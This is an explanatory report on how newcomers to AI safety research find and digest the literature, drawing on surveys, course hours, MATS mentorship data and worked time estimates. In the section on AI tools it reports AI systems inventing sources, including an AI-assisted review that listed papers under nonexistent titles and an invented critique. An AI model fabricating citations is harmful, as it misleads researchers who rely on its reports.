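A clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently joined the field, most of whom had become interested in AI safety between 6 and 18 months earlier. Nearly all of them said the field was hard to navigate. It had many topics and people to follow, and few introductions for beginners. People from unusual backgrounds, such as psychology or product management, had particular trouble.

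Yet most of the 14 mentioned no problem keeping up with important information. Only some complained that it was poorly organised and scattered across LessWrong, personal blogs, Twitter and news sites.

These answers are compatible, because a newcomer who follows a forum and a newsletter will hear about most important new work but may still not know how it fits together or which part to study first. The interviewees were also talking about careers when they said the field was hard to navigate. One wanted to work on interpretability but didn't know what research would be useful, and thought only people at a few organisations could say. More reading might not have solved that, so not all of this difficulty should be counted as search time.

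The interviewer found most of the 14 interviewees through an online workspace for people interested in alignment. People have to know a little about the field to find the workspace, so the sample probably leaves out the most confused beginners. But the invitation said the interviews would be about people's problems, which may have discouraged those who were doing well from taking part.

Other newcomers describe similar difficulties. *Please help me find research on aspiring AI Safety folk*, by someone planning programmes for the field, reports that technical people felt overwhelmed by the amount of material and saw no clear way through it. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research*, by someone who had a grant for six months of study, warns that the most useful reading is rarely obvious and that working out what it is can take "actual focused thought". It suggests following one's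 own curiosity as a shortcut. None of these accounts gives a number of hours, and people would struggle to supply one, since few record how long they spend deciding what to read.

### Wanting help that already exists

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked them what information they were missing and what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academic respondents were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas than respondents working in industry, who were much more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to impress employers.

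One likely explanation is that academics already had somewhere to do research and needed to know what to work on, whereas engineers first needed a way to leave their jobs. But only 27 academics and 38 people from industry answered the question about missing information, and only 31 academics and 89 people from industry answered the one about what would help. The organiser estimated that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

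That organiser, Linda Linsefors, later recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had wanted some kind of help that already existed. Linsefors couldn't remember the figure but thought it was "in the range 20%-70%". This is a loose memory and a wide range, but even at 20 percent, one respondent in five lacked help they could have used straight away if they had known about it. This is among the clearest evidence in these surveys that people struggle to find what already exists.

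Linsefors also published replies to some of the respondents' wishes, which show that some of the resources said to exist already only partly met the request. One person wanted a searchable, frequently updated database of papers on AI safety. Linsefors suggested two, one of which held everything summarised in a popular newsletter. It was up to date but incomplete, and users could search it only with the browser's find function. Someone else wanted online courses with quizzes, and got a link to the lessons that one project had finished before its money ran out. Better search would not have helped the respondent who asked employers for a detailed list of what a safety researcher should know, because, according to Linsefors, nobody knew exactly.

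Resource lists can themselves become hard to navigate. In *Lots of links*, Linsefors describes everything in this fast-growing field as "a bit of a mess" and advises people who feel overwhelmed to ask a volunteer group for guidance or look only at the highlighted links. The page was last updated in December 2024, so it lacks two years of new work.

### Which resources people found useful

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, ran a broader survey in June and July 2022. People rated resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). He received 99 usable sets of ratings.

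| Resource | Average, all respondents | Average, people trying to move into alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| AXRP podcast | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The top four all let people ask questions, which may help them digest difficult ideas faster. But AI Safety Camp ought to be more useful than a podcast, because participants spend weeks on a project and people could rate a podcast after half an hour of listening. Dividing usefulness by hours spent would be fairer, but Filan didn't collect the hours. The groups of raters were also small, as the published totals imply that about 64 people rated the 80,000 Hours podcast, about 35 rated conversations and no more than 25 rated the camp.

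Newcomers and paid researchers were both very likely to recommend AGI Safety Fundamentals as a starting point for newcomers, with an average of 3.7 on a similar scale. Paid researchers distinguished sharply between audiences, rating AXRP 3.3 as a recommendation to their peers but only 1.9 for newcomers. A beginner may therefore get a better list by asking experts what a newcomer should read than by asking what they read themselves.

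Filan also asked how many years people had been interested in alignment and how many years, if any, they had been paid for technical work on it. The results are public. For the 30 respondents in paid technical work, subtracting years of paid work from years of interest would give a rough time from first interest to first paid work. Filan didn't publish this calculation, and it would cover only people who had succeeded. The survey also included 68 people trying to move into a technical alignment career, whose years of interest show how long they had taken so far. Using both groups would be less misleading.

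Neither number would measure how long it takes to find and digest the literature. Someone who has been interested in alignment for five years might have read for 50 hours or for 2,000.

### How much working researchers read

In another 2022 survey, a team that wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers asked 22 people how they worked. About half of them shared their research mainly on the AI Alignment Forum. One respondent estimated that reading took perhaps 10 percent of their working time. Another estimated 20 percent, with 50 percent for programming experiments and 15 percent for developing ideas, and said the shares varied wildly from week to week.

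Ten to 20 percent of a 40-hour week is four to eight hours. Over 48 weeks, that is about 190 to 380 hours, several times the length of an introductory course. The percentages are estimates from two people who already knew the field. A newcomer has years of earlier work to catch up on and would probably need to spend a larger share of the week reading, at least at first.

Respondents' complaints suggest that finding the literature was only part of the problem. One respondent wanted a way to discover whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name, which would save search time. The same person had trouble understanding what other people wrote and wanted someone to sit down and explain it. Another respondent doubted that tools for handling large bodies of literature would help alignment much, because the harder task was to understand the half-formed ideas of a few people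 who knew what they were doing. Understanding such ideas is part of digesting the literature, and a longer reading list would add to the time it takes.

One person got little from reading about an idea unless they had already been thinking about it. This supports Nanda's advice to start research after a month of basics. Someone who is stuck on a problem will probably understand a paper about it faster than someone reading it in case it becomes useful.

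### The hours in an introductory course

An introductory course saves most of the initial search time because somebody else has chosen the reading. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course has six units, each with two to three hours of reading and writing followed by two hours of discussion in an expert-led group of about eight. The reading and writing take 12 to 18 hours in total, and BlueDot Impact advertises the whole course as 30 hours over six days or six weeks.

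BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking its 25-hour course on AI strategy before the 30-hour course, and offers a two-hour introduction for people who don't know how language models are trained. All three would take 57 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. At five hours a week, the two longer courses would take 11 weeks.

The 2023 introductory course was about as long. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, participants read and discussed material for eight weeks, then worked on a project for four, at around four hours a week, or about 48 hours in total. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a university reading group, lasts eight weeks and has no work outside its weekly meetings.

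These lengths reflect how much time people with jobs and degrees will give to an unfamiliar subject, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to learn the field. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer reports coming away with "at least a working map" of several areas they had not seriously looked at before. This seems a fair description of what 30 hours can achieve. In a survey of 61 people about AGI Safety Fundamentals, many named more reading among their next steps after the course.

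Other guides to the field allow more time. Rogers-Smith suggests about 50 hours of reading on a single topic just to test one's fit for conceptual research, and the seven-level self-study plan gives at least 100 to 200 hours to AI safety fundamentals. On these figures, someone studying full-time could get a general idea of the field in about one to five weeks and read seriously about one topic in a little over a week more. At five hours a week, the same reading would take about four months to a year.

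Other participants can also help newcomers find literature. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant in another course describes a group chat that continued between classes, where members shared papers, articles, podcasts and LessWrong posts. A recommendation from someone at the same stage may suit a beginner better than one from an expert, but it also gives them more to read.

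When MATS required its fellows to read the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and attend discussion groups, they valued it less than other fellows valued a similar optional reading list. MATS concluded that compulsory activities took time away from research and that fellows knew best what they needed.

This is weak evidence about beginners. Many MATS fellows already know the material, so a compulsory introduction mostly repeats what they know. People also tend to think better of activities they chose, whether or not they learn more from them. And MATS was comparing different groups of fellows. Still, it suggests that a set curriculum is most useful at the beginning, when people know too little to choose for themselves.

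### What AI tools change

AI tools can probably shorten search time a good deal. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) studied researchers who talked aloud as they used such tools in the early stages of a project. They reported finding relevant papers faster and getting useful summaries to start from, especially in fields that were new to them, as alignment is to newcomers. They still wanted to do the careful reading themselves.

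An interviewee in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) said that an AI tool could write a query for a medical database in seconds or a couple of minutes, but that reading the results was still the most time-consuming part. If people spend most of their time reading, even instant search will save them only a little.

AI is also quite good at throwing out irrelevant material. The tool in *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) agreed with human researchers on 90 percent of the sources that were not relevant to their study. Choosing the few best sources seems to be harder. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers chose the 31 most relevant papers from a set of 280 and compared them with the 31 that the AI model Claude had rated highest. Only six papers were on both lists, which is not much better than the three or four expected by chance.

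Claude may still have chosen well despite the disagreement. All 280 papers had already passed a screen for relevance, so the differences between them may have been slight, and another pair of researchers might also have disagreed with the first. But a newcomer who reads only an AI tool's top choices may get a very different picture of a field than an experienced researcher would have given them.

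The most recent test, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), gives a similar impression. Researchers compared five AI tools with a benchmark of 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-western Europe. They found that the tools could help with a literature review but that someone had to check their work at every step. They also argued that students whose understanding of the literature was no deeper than the AI-written reviews would be unable to place their own research within the field. The test covered one topic, with one run of each tool and two reviewers, so the tools might do better or worse on other subjects.

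Researchers in a user study for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) had to verify what AI tools told them, which was slow and demanding. One of the drug development interviewees stopped using AI to find papers after it invented too many sources. Participants in *HiPaper* (2026) also worried about the quality of AI-assisted search and preferred to screen papers themselves, using titles, venues, keywords and citations. This is harder for newcomers, who may not recognise the venues or know which citations are impressive.

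The evidence on digestion is more mixed. A chatbot can explain a difficult passage as many times as a reader likes, which partly meets the request of the 2022 respondent who wanted someone to sit down with them. In Olah and Carter's terms, this lowers *b* without extra work by the writer. But readers can also use a summary instead of reading the paper. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites studies of ordinary web search in which AI made people more efficient but was also associated with shallower engagement and fewer visits to the original sources. People using an academic search engine may behave differently, because they are usually looking for the sources themselves.

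In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), students on a graduate astronomy course disagreed about whether AI had saved them time. One who had known very little about the subject said that reviewing the literature without AI would have delayed the start of the project. Another saved no time overall, and learned most of what they knew about the research area by reading the original papers. Both could be right, because the first was mainly describing how soon they could begin and the second what they eventually understood. For a newcomer to alignment, AI might bring the first project forward by weeks but do little for the understanding they need later.

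None of these studies followed people learning alignment research. The closest example is the review by Arb Research, whose team used AI in 2025 to filter and sort thousands of links. The team gave the AI only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but it systematically missed things, so they went through the filtered links by hand. Even so, a reader from AE Studio found that the review had listed three of the company's papers under plausible but nonexistent titles, along with a critique of the company's work that didn't exist. The reader suspected that an AI had made them up. The links to the three papers were correct.

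## What mentorship and supervised research add

A newcomer with a good mentor can skip much of the search for what to read, because the mentor already knows which texts matter. Mentors also help with things that reading can't, such as choosing a question or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. It is hard to say how much time this saves, because most of the evidence comes from MATS, which has asked fellows, alumni and mentors for their opinions but has not published a comparison with similar people who had no mentor.

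### What a mentor does

A mentor usually starts by finding a question the newcomer can make progress on in the time available. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports that about a quarter of the fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the rest were in between. One fellow thought they "would have worked on far less promising stuff" without their mentor's judgement.

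Mentors also narrow what newcomers read. MATS offered a four-session general alignment course before the summer research began, but around 25 percent of fellows attended no sessions and only about 15 percent attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some told fellows not to prioritize the course. A mentor's list helps people start on one project sooner, but it can leave gaps in their knowledge. A former fellow said that MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely, which may have weakened their grasp of the field's main research agendas.

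Once experiments begin, the mentor can catch mistakes early. A beginner working alone might spend a month on work based on a misunderstanding, while one who meets a mentor weekly may lose only a week. This depends on the mentor examining the work closely, and about half of the summer fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project. During the 2024 extension, MATS found that fellows mostly struggled with research methods and the details of machine learning code, and often had to solve these problems by trial and error.

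Research taste is harder to pass on. A mentor can explain why one idea looks promising and another doesn't, and the newcomer gradually learns to predict the mentor's judgment. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is much faster than testing every idea by experiment. Some MATS mentors value taste so much that they encourage fellows to switch projects often, even if the fellows finish less. These fellows may take longer to produce a first result but be ready to choose their own questions sooner. The opposite may be true of a fellow given a well-chosen, ready-made project.

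Finally, the mentor vouches for the newcomer. MATS considered mentors' endorsements, along with research plans and outside funding, when it chose who could continue into the extension. A recommendation can shorten the wait for a job without making the newcomer a better researcher. Needing one also gives fellows a reason to hide their difficulties from the mentor, who is the person best placed to help.

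Mentorship takes surprisingly little of the mentor's time. In the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. Over ten weeks that is 20 to 30 hours. Even so, 95 percent of mentors said that another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. The fellow works about 400 hours over the same period, so if mentorship speeds people up a great deal, it must do so mainly by improving how they use the remaining 370 or so hours.

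### How alumni rated mentors and peers

In MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni, 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers.

This doesn't necessarily mean that peers mattered more, because the percentages combine two answers. When winter 2023–24 fellows rated the programme, 38 percent called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their peers. Mentors and peers also help in different ways. A mentor may be available for two hours a week, while other fellows are there all day. One summer 2023 fellow guessed that constant discussion with peers had improved the way they refined their own research "perhaps by a factor of 3".

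People new to the field may gain the most from being around other fellows. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation credited mentors with more of what they gained from MATS. Those fellows probably already had colleagues to talk to.

Some alumni described learning through conversation what others might try to learn from papers. One said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship, and that this was how they built the understanding of transformers they used in their research. Another said they got a better picture of the field by "osmosis", from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties.

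Mentorship can replace some reading, especially the reading newcomers find hardest, where they have to work out how scattered ideas fit together. A researcher can explain those connections in an hour and answer questions as they come up. But a conversation helps only the people present, and the mentor has to repeat it for the next group.

The quality of mentorship varied. MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. During the final two or three weeks, one winter fellow met their remote mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and spent most of that time reporting progress. Even good research supervision doesn't teach everything. An alumnus who had been a machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

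Only one alumnus, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, put a number on how much faster they had learned. In a testimonial that Longterm Wiki reproduces from MATS's website, Larsen says the programme more than tripled their rate of learning. At that rate, ten weeks at MATS would replace more than 30 weeks of study alone. But programmes tend to publish favourable testimonials, and Larsen's alternative was to study infra-Bayesianism, a difficult mathematical theory, without help. Someone with a clearer plan for independent study would probably gain less.

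### Whether fellows measurably improved

MATS tries to develop three qualities in its fellows: depth (technical skill in their chosen area), breadth (knowledge of the field's research agendas) and research taste. The summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 retrospectives report scores for all three on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors' average rating, depth | 7.0 | 7.4 |
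| Mentors' average rating, breadth | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Mentors' average rating, taste | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Change in fellows' own rating, depth | No before-and-after figure | +1.53 |
| Change in fellows' own rating, breadth | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| Change in fellows' own rating, taste | No before-and-after figure | +1.35 |

Mentors scored fellows only once per programme, halfway through in the winter, so their scores can't show growth. The scores are also suspiciously high. Mentors rated the typical fellow's depth well above 5, which meant "average for a researcher in this domain". In the summer, a taste score of 7 meant that someone could usually find and pursue good research directions independently. If these ratings were accurate, most fellows were already competent by a demanding standard, and many must have been close to it when they arrived.

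More likely, the mentors were generous or didn't follow the definitions closely. One reader of the summer retrospective pointed out that people tend to inflate scores on scales like these. A mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt bad giving 9s or 10s unless the person obviously deserved them.

The fellows' own ratings changed, but the change is hard to interpret. On the winter scale for taste, 5 meant they could tell when a project was stuck, and 10 meant they could lead a research team. Someone who gained 1.35 points every ten weeks would get from 5 to 10 in about 37 weeks, but Gleave and colleagues think it takes around five years to become a research lead. Either the later points take much longer to earn or fellows overestimated their progress, and probably both are true. Fellows would also have learned something in those ten weeks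 without MATS.

Separate scores for depth, breadth and taste may not measure separate abilities. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a page of the unsigned analysis of MATS data, examined later mentors' ratings of skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single factor explained 60 to 69 percent of the variation in each of four cohorts, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected if the ratings were unrelated. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Some of the overlap could be real, because some people are good at everything, but there is no obvious reason why committed fellows should also be better at running experiments.

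In the same analysis, MATS reports that mentors' most recent average scores stayed between 7.2 and 7.5, from the sixth cohort in summer 2024 to the ninth. Admission became much more competitive over the years, so mentors may have raised their expectations as fellows improved. If so, these scores can't show whether newcomers now become competent faster than before.

At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75 percent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment research. Over 60 percent did at the end of the following winter's programme. In the survey at the end of the 2024 extension, most of the 16 respondents worried about whether they had the technical skills and experience that jobs required, even after about six months of supported research.

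### Research managers

MATS introduced research managers partly because mentors have little time. A research manager meets each fellow every week, asks how the project is going and what is holding it up, and passes a summary to the mentor. Ethan Perez, the first mentor to try this, said these summaries provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins.

In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow estimated that a research manager had helped them accomplish 10 percent more and had given them 10 extra productive hours, which is only 2.5 percent of ten full-time weeks. Both estimates could be right if the meetings mainly helped fellows choose better tasks, but people may also be bad at guessing such figures. The average estimate was 21 hours, so some fellows reported much larger gains than others. One experienced researcher saw little need for help staying on track.

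Research managers mattered more during the extension, when mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. This suggests that some of what people get from supervision is structure and encouragement, which someone other than a senior alignment researcher can provide. But 40 percent of the mentors who worked with a research manager thought the manager could have had more research experience.

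### The same few bad ideas

The boldest estimate of how much time mentorship saves comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who trained about a dozen people at MATS in the summer of 2022. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he argues that newcomers keep arriving with the same few plans and need about five years to get from there to "something plausibly useful".

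The most common plan is to train an AI to help align other AIs, for example by finding problems in their plans. Wentworth guesses that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest something like this. Others propose training AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods in which an AI infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Wentworth himself started with one of these methods.

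Wentworth thinks people move on faster if they look for flaws in their own plans. In one exercise he recommends, one side proposes a solution and the other looks for ways it could fail. Earlier experience also helps, but not always enough to be worth seeking out. Wentworth had spent about five years on related problems, which he thinks saved him three or four years. He expects slower progress from people who concentrate on the details of one approach and rarely argue with anyone who thinks differently.

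At MATS, Wentworth's group criticised one another's plans and changed direction often. They spent two days learning to imagine what Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. The median participant's project ideas seemed to Wentworth as good as those of a typical person three years further along, so he estimated that the programme had saved that participant about three years.

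That would cut the path from five years to two, a very large effect for one summer. Wentworth calls his impressions "highly subjective and tentative" and says the five-year figure rests on very limited data. He was also judging his own students, who had practised predicting his objections and so would propose ideas he found more sensible, whether or not the ideas were better.

Other researchers disputed that the first ideas were bad. Evan Hubinger replied that they were reasonable directions, but were "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than solutions. His view gained some support in 2024, when MATS planned to increase its share of work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, often with help from other AIs. A newcomer who arrived in 2022 with the idea Wentworth considered the most common bad one might have done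 better to keep working on it.

Another commenter's experience fits both views. Someone took them through Wentworth's exercise at a conference, which helped them see that their research ideas "were actually research topics". With a mentor's help, a newcomer can turn such a topic into a question small enough for a ten-week project without spending five years on preparation, but learning to do it without help may well take years.

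Mentors may also pass on their mistakes. Radford Neal suggested that progress might depend on a newcomer noticing that the standard objection to an idea is wrong. This is harder for someone used to hearing a mentor dismiss such ideas, and Neal thought it was easier to question an objection in a paper than one made in person. Wentworth answered that he gave his students very little direct feedback for this reason, and that they were meant to find the flaws in their plans with their peers. He reported that participants sometimes said they had predicted his objection and still disagreed with it.

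### Faster growth or stronger people?

MATS fellows do well, but they might have done well without the program. MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 percent of their applicants. The most experienced mentors probably attract the strongest applicants, so their fellows' success can't show how much the mentoring helped.

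Nanda's selection was especially thorough. He admitted 30 people to a month of online training that winter, then chose 10 for the research phase, mainly based on their performance in a two-week research sprint. These fellows had therefore shown they could do research quickly before their main supervised projects began. This helps explain how people he mentors can publish within months, but it also suggests that an average newcomer with the same mentor would be less likely to do so.

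How much MATS added also depends on what fellows would have done without it. When asked about that winter, 24 percent said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said alignment research with one. For the second group, MATS may have replaced one mentor with another.

Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would be a fairer test. Suppose 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second had produced a useful result 18 months later. If the groups were similar at the start, the programme would account for roughly 15 of the 60 percentage points. Recording the date of each result would also show how many months the programme saved.

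No AI safety programme is known to have published such a comparison, though economists use the method elsewhere. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studies how a publication affects a researcher's career by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected.

MATS already has much of what it would need. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, describes a tracker with 584 entries that include paper and citation counts for fellows from the fifth to ninth cohorts. Once enough time has passed, someone could look up the same information for the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. But with 63 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points, so MATS would have to combine several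 cohorts or work with other programmes.

Many rejected applicants try again, so some who narrowly missed a place in one round will become fellows in a later one, and others will find a mentor elsewhere. Excluding them would remove some of the most determined people from the rejected group and make the programme look better than it is, but including them would measure the effect of getting a place in a particular round, which is smaller than the effect of having a mentor at all.

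## How the time divides between reading, technical practice and mentorship

No known study has recorded how newcomers to alignment research divide their hours between reading, technical practice and work with a mentor. MATS's operations director logged the hours he spent changing careers, but he wasn't training to do research. For researchers, the best available estimate comes from adding up the hours in a study plan and a fellowship and making assumptions about how people spend them.

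### An estimate for a beginner

Suppose Carla, who has no technical background, works through the seven levels of *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* and then joins a 12-week fellowship, the length MATS announced for summer 2026. The seven levels take 700 to 1,400 hours. Only the first, which takes 100 to 200 hours, is about AI safety itself, so it makes up a seventh of her study time. If she works 40 hours a week, the fellowship adds 480 hours, and the first level's share falls to about a tenth of the total.

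A tenth is probably too low, because it leaves out all of Carla's later reading on alignment. The papers suggested for Level 6 include work on interpretability and on teaching AI systems what people prefer. At Level 7 she looks for open questions, and during the fellowship she reads about her project. Counting this reading would raise the estimate but require more assumptions.

| Number used | Where it comes from |
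|---|---|
| 150 hours for each level | Assumed: the middle of the plan's 100 to 200 |
| All of Level 1 spent on alignment literature | Assumed: the level also includes some writing and discussion |
| Half of all study time spent reading or watching lectures | The plan's rough estimate |
| 12 weeks of fellowship | MATS's announcement for summer 2026 |
| 40 hours a week | Assumed |
| A third of Levels 6 and 7 spent reading alignment papers | Assumed |
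| A fifth of the fellowship spent reading alignment papers | Assumed: one working researcher's estimate of their own reading |
| 2 hours a week with a mentor | Assumed: the median in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme |

On these numbers, Carla's path to the end of the fellowship takes 1,530 hours.

| Activity | Counting only Level 1 as alignment literature | Counting later alignment papers too |
|---|---|---|
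| Alignment literature | 150 hours (10%) | 346 hours (23%) |
| Other reading and lectures | 375 hours (25%) | 275 hours (18%) |
| Building and testing things while studying | 525 hours (34%) | 525 hours (34%) |
| Fellowship research without the mentor | 456 hours (30%) | 360 hours (24%) |
| Time with the mentor | 24 hours (2%) | 24 hours (2%) |

Carla therefore spends 10 to 25 percent of her time on the alignment literature. All her reading, including machine learning textbooks and lectures, takes about 40 percent. Most of the rest is practice, first on exercises and then on research.

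The result is almost the same whether every level takes 100 hours or 200, but it changes more if some levels take much longer than others. In the pessimistic case where reproducing five papers takes 1,100 hours, Level 1 would be 6 percent of the total. If Carla's whole introduction to the field were BlueDot's three courses, which take 57 hours, that share would be 4 percent.

The length of the fellowship also affects the estimates, though less than one might expect. The autumn 2026 MATS programme ran for ten weeks, and using its 400 hours instead of 480 changes both estimates by less than one percentage point. MATS also planned to offer some summer 2026 fellows an extension of at least six months. Another 26 weeks at 40 hours a week would lower the share for Level 1 to 6 percent, but the higher estimate would stay at about 22 percent because Carla would keep reading papers during the extension.

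Carla's 12-week fellowship contains almost a third of her hours but only a tenth of the calendar time, because her study takes 105 weeks at ten hours a week. Any wait for a fellowship place would reduce its share of the calendar time further.

### Why the literature takes a larger share for some people

People who already have technical skills probably spend a larger share of their time on alignment literature than other newcomers do. They need fewer hours for everything else but about as many for the literature, because their earlier work probably taught them little about alignment.

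Daniel has worked for several years as a machine learning engineer. If he can skip Levels 2 to 5, which cover programming, machine learning and transformers, and otherwise does what Carla does, he saves 600 hours. The literature's share then rises to between 16 and 37 percent, even though he reads no more than she does. If he can skip Level 6 too, the range becomes 19 to 38 percent. He might also read technical papers faster than Carla, which would lower the higher figure.

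Elif wants to do conceptual research. In this example, she takes only Level 1 and Level 3, which covers mathematics and basic machine learning. She then studies four alignment topics, spending 50 hours reading about each and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The hours per topic come from Rogers-Smith's suggested test of fit, but the number of topics is an assumption, chosen because conceptual researchers have to understand several rival ways of thinking. After that she joins the same fellowship as the others.

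| | Carla (beginner) | Daniel (engineer) | Elif (conceptual researcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, AI safety | 150 hours | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Other levels of the plan | 900 hours | 300 hours | 150 hours |
| Reading on four alignment topics | 0 | 0 | 200 hours |
| Trying to say something new | 0 | 0 | 200 hours |
| Fellowship | 480 hours | 480 hours | 480 hours |
| Total | 1,530 hours | 930 hours | 1,180 hours |
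| Literature's share, lower estimate | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Literature's share, higher estimate | 23% | 37% | 43% |

Elif's reading share is the highest because she reads more and needs less technical training. Her higher estimate assumes that reading takes up a third of the time she spends trying to say something new and a fifth of the fellowship. Using four topics makes only a moderate difference, since the lower estimate would be 26 percent with two topics and 33 percent with six.

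Some evidence supports treating conceptual work differently. In the 2022 survey of how alignment researchers work, people doing conceptual research listed forum posts and papers among their main uses of time, while programmers said that writing and debugging code took by far the most time. One respondent put coding at 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability work. But experienced conceptual researchers don't necessarily spend most of their time reading. One spent 45 percent of their time writing and editing posts, and another spent 60 percent thinking alone.

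All three paths end with a fellowship, which at best produces a first useful result. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years, or 9,600 hours at 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year. Level 1 would take less than 2 percent of that time. The share of those five years spent reading the literature would depend almost entirely on how much the person kept reading once they were doing research.

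Daniel's total also leaves out his years as an engineer, and counting them would make the literature's share much smaller.

### Few hours with a mentor, but a large barrier

Carla spends less than 2 percent of her time with her mentor, but mentorship is not a small part of the problem for newcomers. A 2024 survey in Australia and New Zealand helps explain why.

The organiser interviewed 35 people about what stood in their way and sorted their answers into 15 barriers. The organiser then asked 37 people to rate each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Of these 37, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to, and 21 did technical work or wanted to.

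| Barrier | All 37 respondents | The 21 in technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid AI safety jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| Confusion about how much they needed to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.08 | 2.50 |
| Difficulty getting career advice | 1.75 | 1.65 |

Lack of mentorship was the biggest barrier for technical people. Lack of feedback was also a much bigger barrier for them than for the 13 people in governance and policy, who rated it 1.23 on average. With groups this small, the 0.08 gap between the ratings for jobs and mentorship in the full sample isn't meaningful, but the difference in the feedback ratings is large enough to take more seriously.

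These ratings don't conflict with the estimate of 2 percent, because they measure how much a problem held people back, not how many hours they spent on something. A newcomer might need only 24 hours with a mentor but spend a year failing to find one, and reasonably rate the lack of mentorship at 5. Another might spend 900 hours learning machine learning from good free courses and say that a lack of training hardly limited them. The ratings also can't be converted into shares of time, because nobody knows how many hours people lose to a barrier rated 3, or "moderately".

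The survey is more useful for showing what an estimate in hours overlooks. People without a mentor may use their time less well. A shortage of local jobs can also stop someone who has finished learning, although it matters less to people who can move abroad or work remotely. The survey can't confirm that reading takes a tenth or a quarter of the time, since none of its 15 questions was about finding or understanding literature. The closest question was about how much people needed to learn, which may have confused them because employers' requirements were unclear.

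MATS fellows gave similar answers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that mentorship, collaborators, experience of a particular research agenda and writing grant proposals were among the obstacles to an alignment career that had shrunk the most. Funding had become a bigger obstacle. Fellows who had just spent ten weeks with a mentor would naturally worry less about finding one and more about supporting themselves after the programme.

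Other evidence also suggests that hours are a poor measure of what support is worth. In the summer of 2023, MATS fellows who used the programme's research coaching spent an average of 3.4 hours in it and, according to MATS, reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours. They valued the coaching at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a minority must have found it far more valuable than the rest. One respondent to the 2022 workflow survey spent less than 2 percent of their time discussing ideas but called it the most valuable part.

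If we assume that Carla's 24 hours with a mentor make her other 456 fellowship hours 10 percent more productive, she gains the equivalent of about 46 hours, nearly twice the time she spent in meetings.

### Which preparation predicts good work

The hours alone don't show which kind of preparation is most useful. Only the analysis of MATS data compares several kinds, and it has no named author, so its results deserve little weight.

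The page *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts. Nothing in their applications strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. Reviewers' judgement of how independently an applicant could do research seemed useful in the two cohorts where it was available, but scores on the standard coding test did not. The page is inconsistent about how much of the variation in ratings the applications explained.

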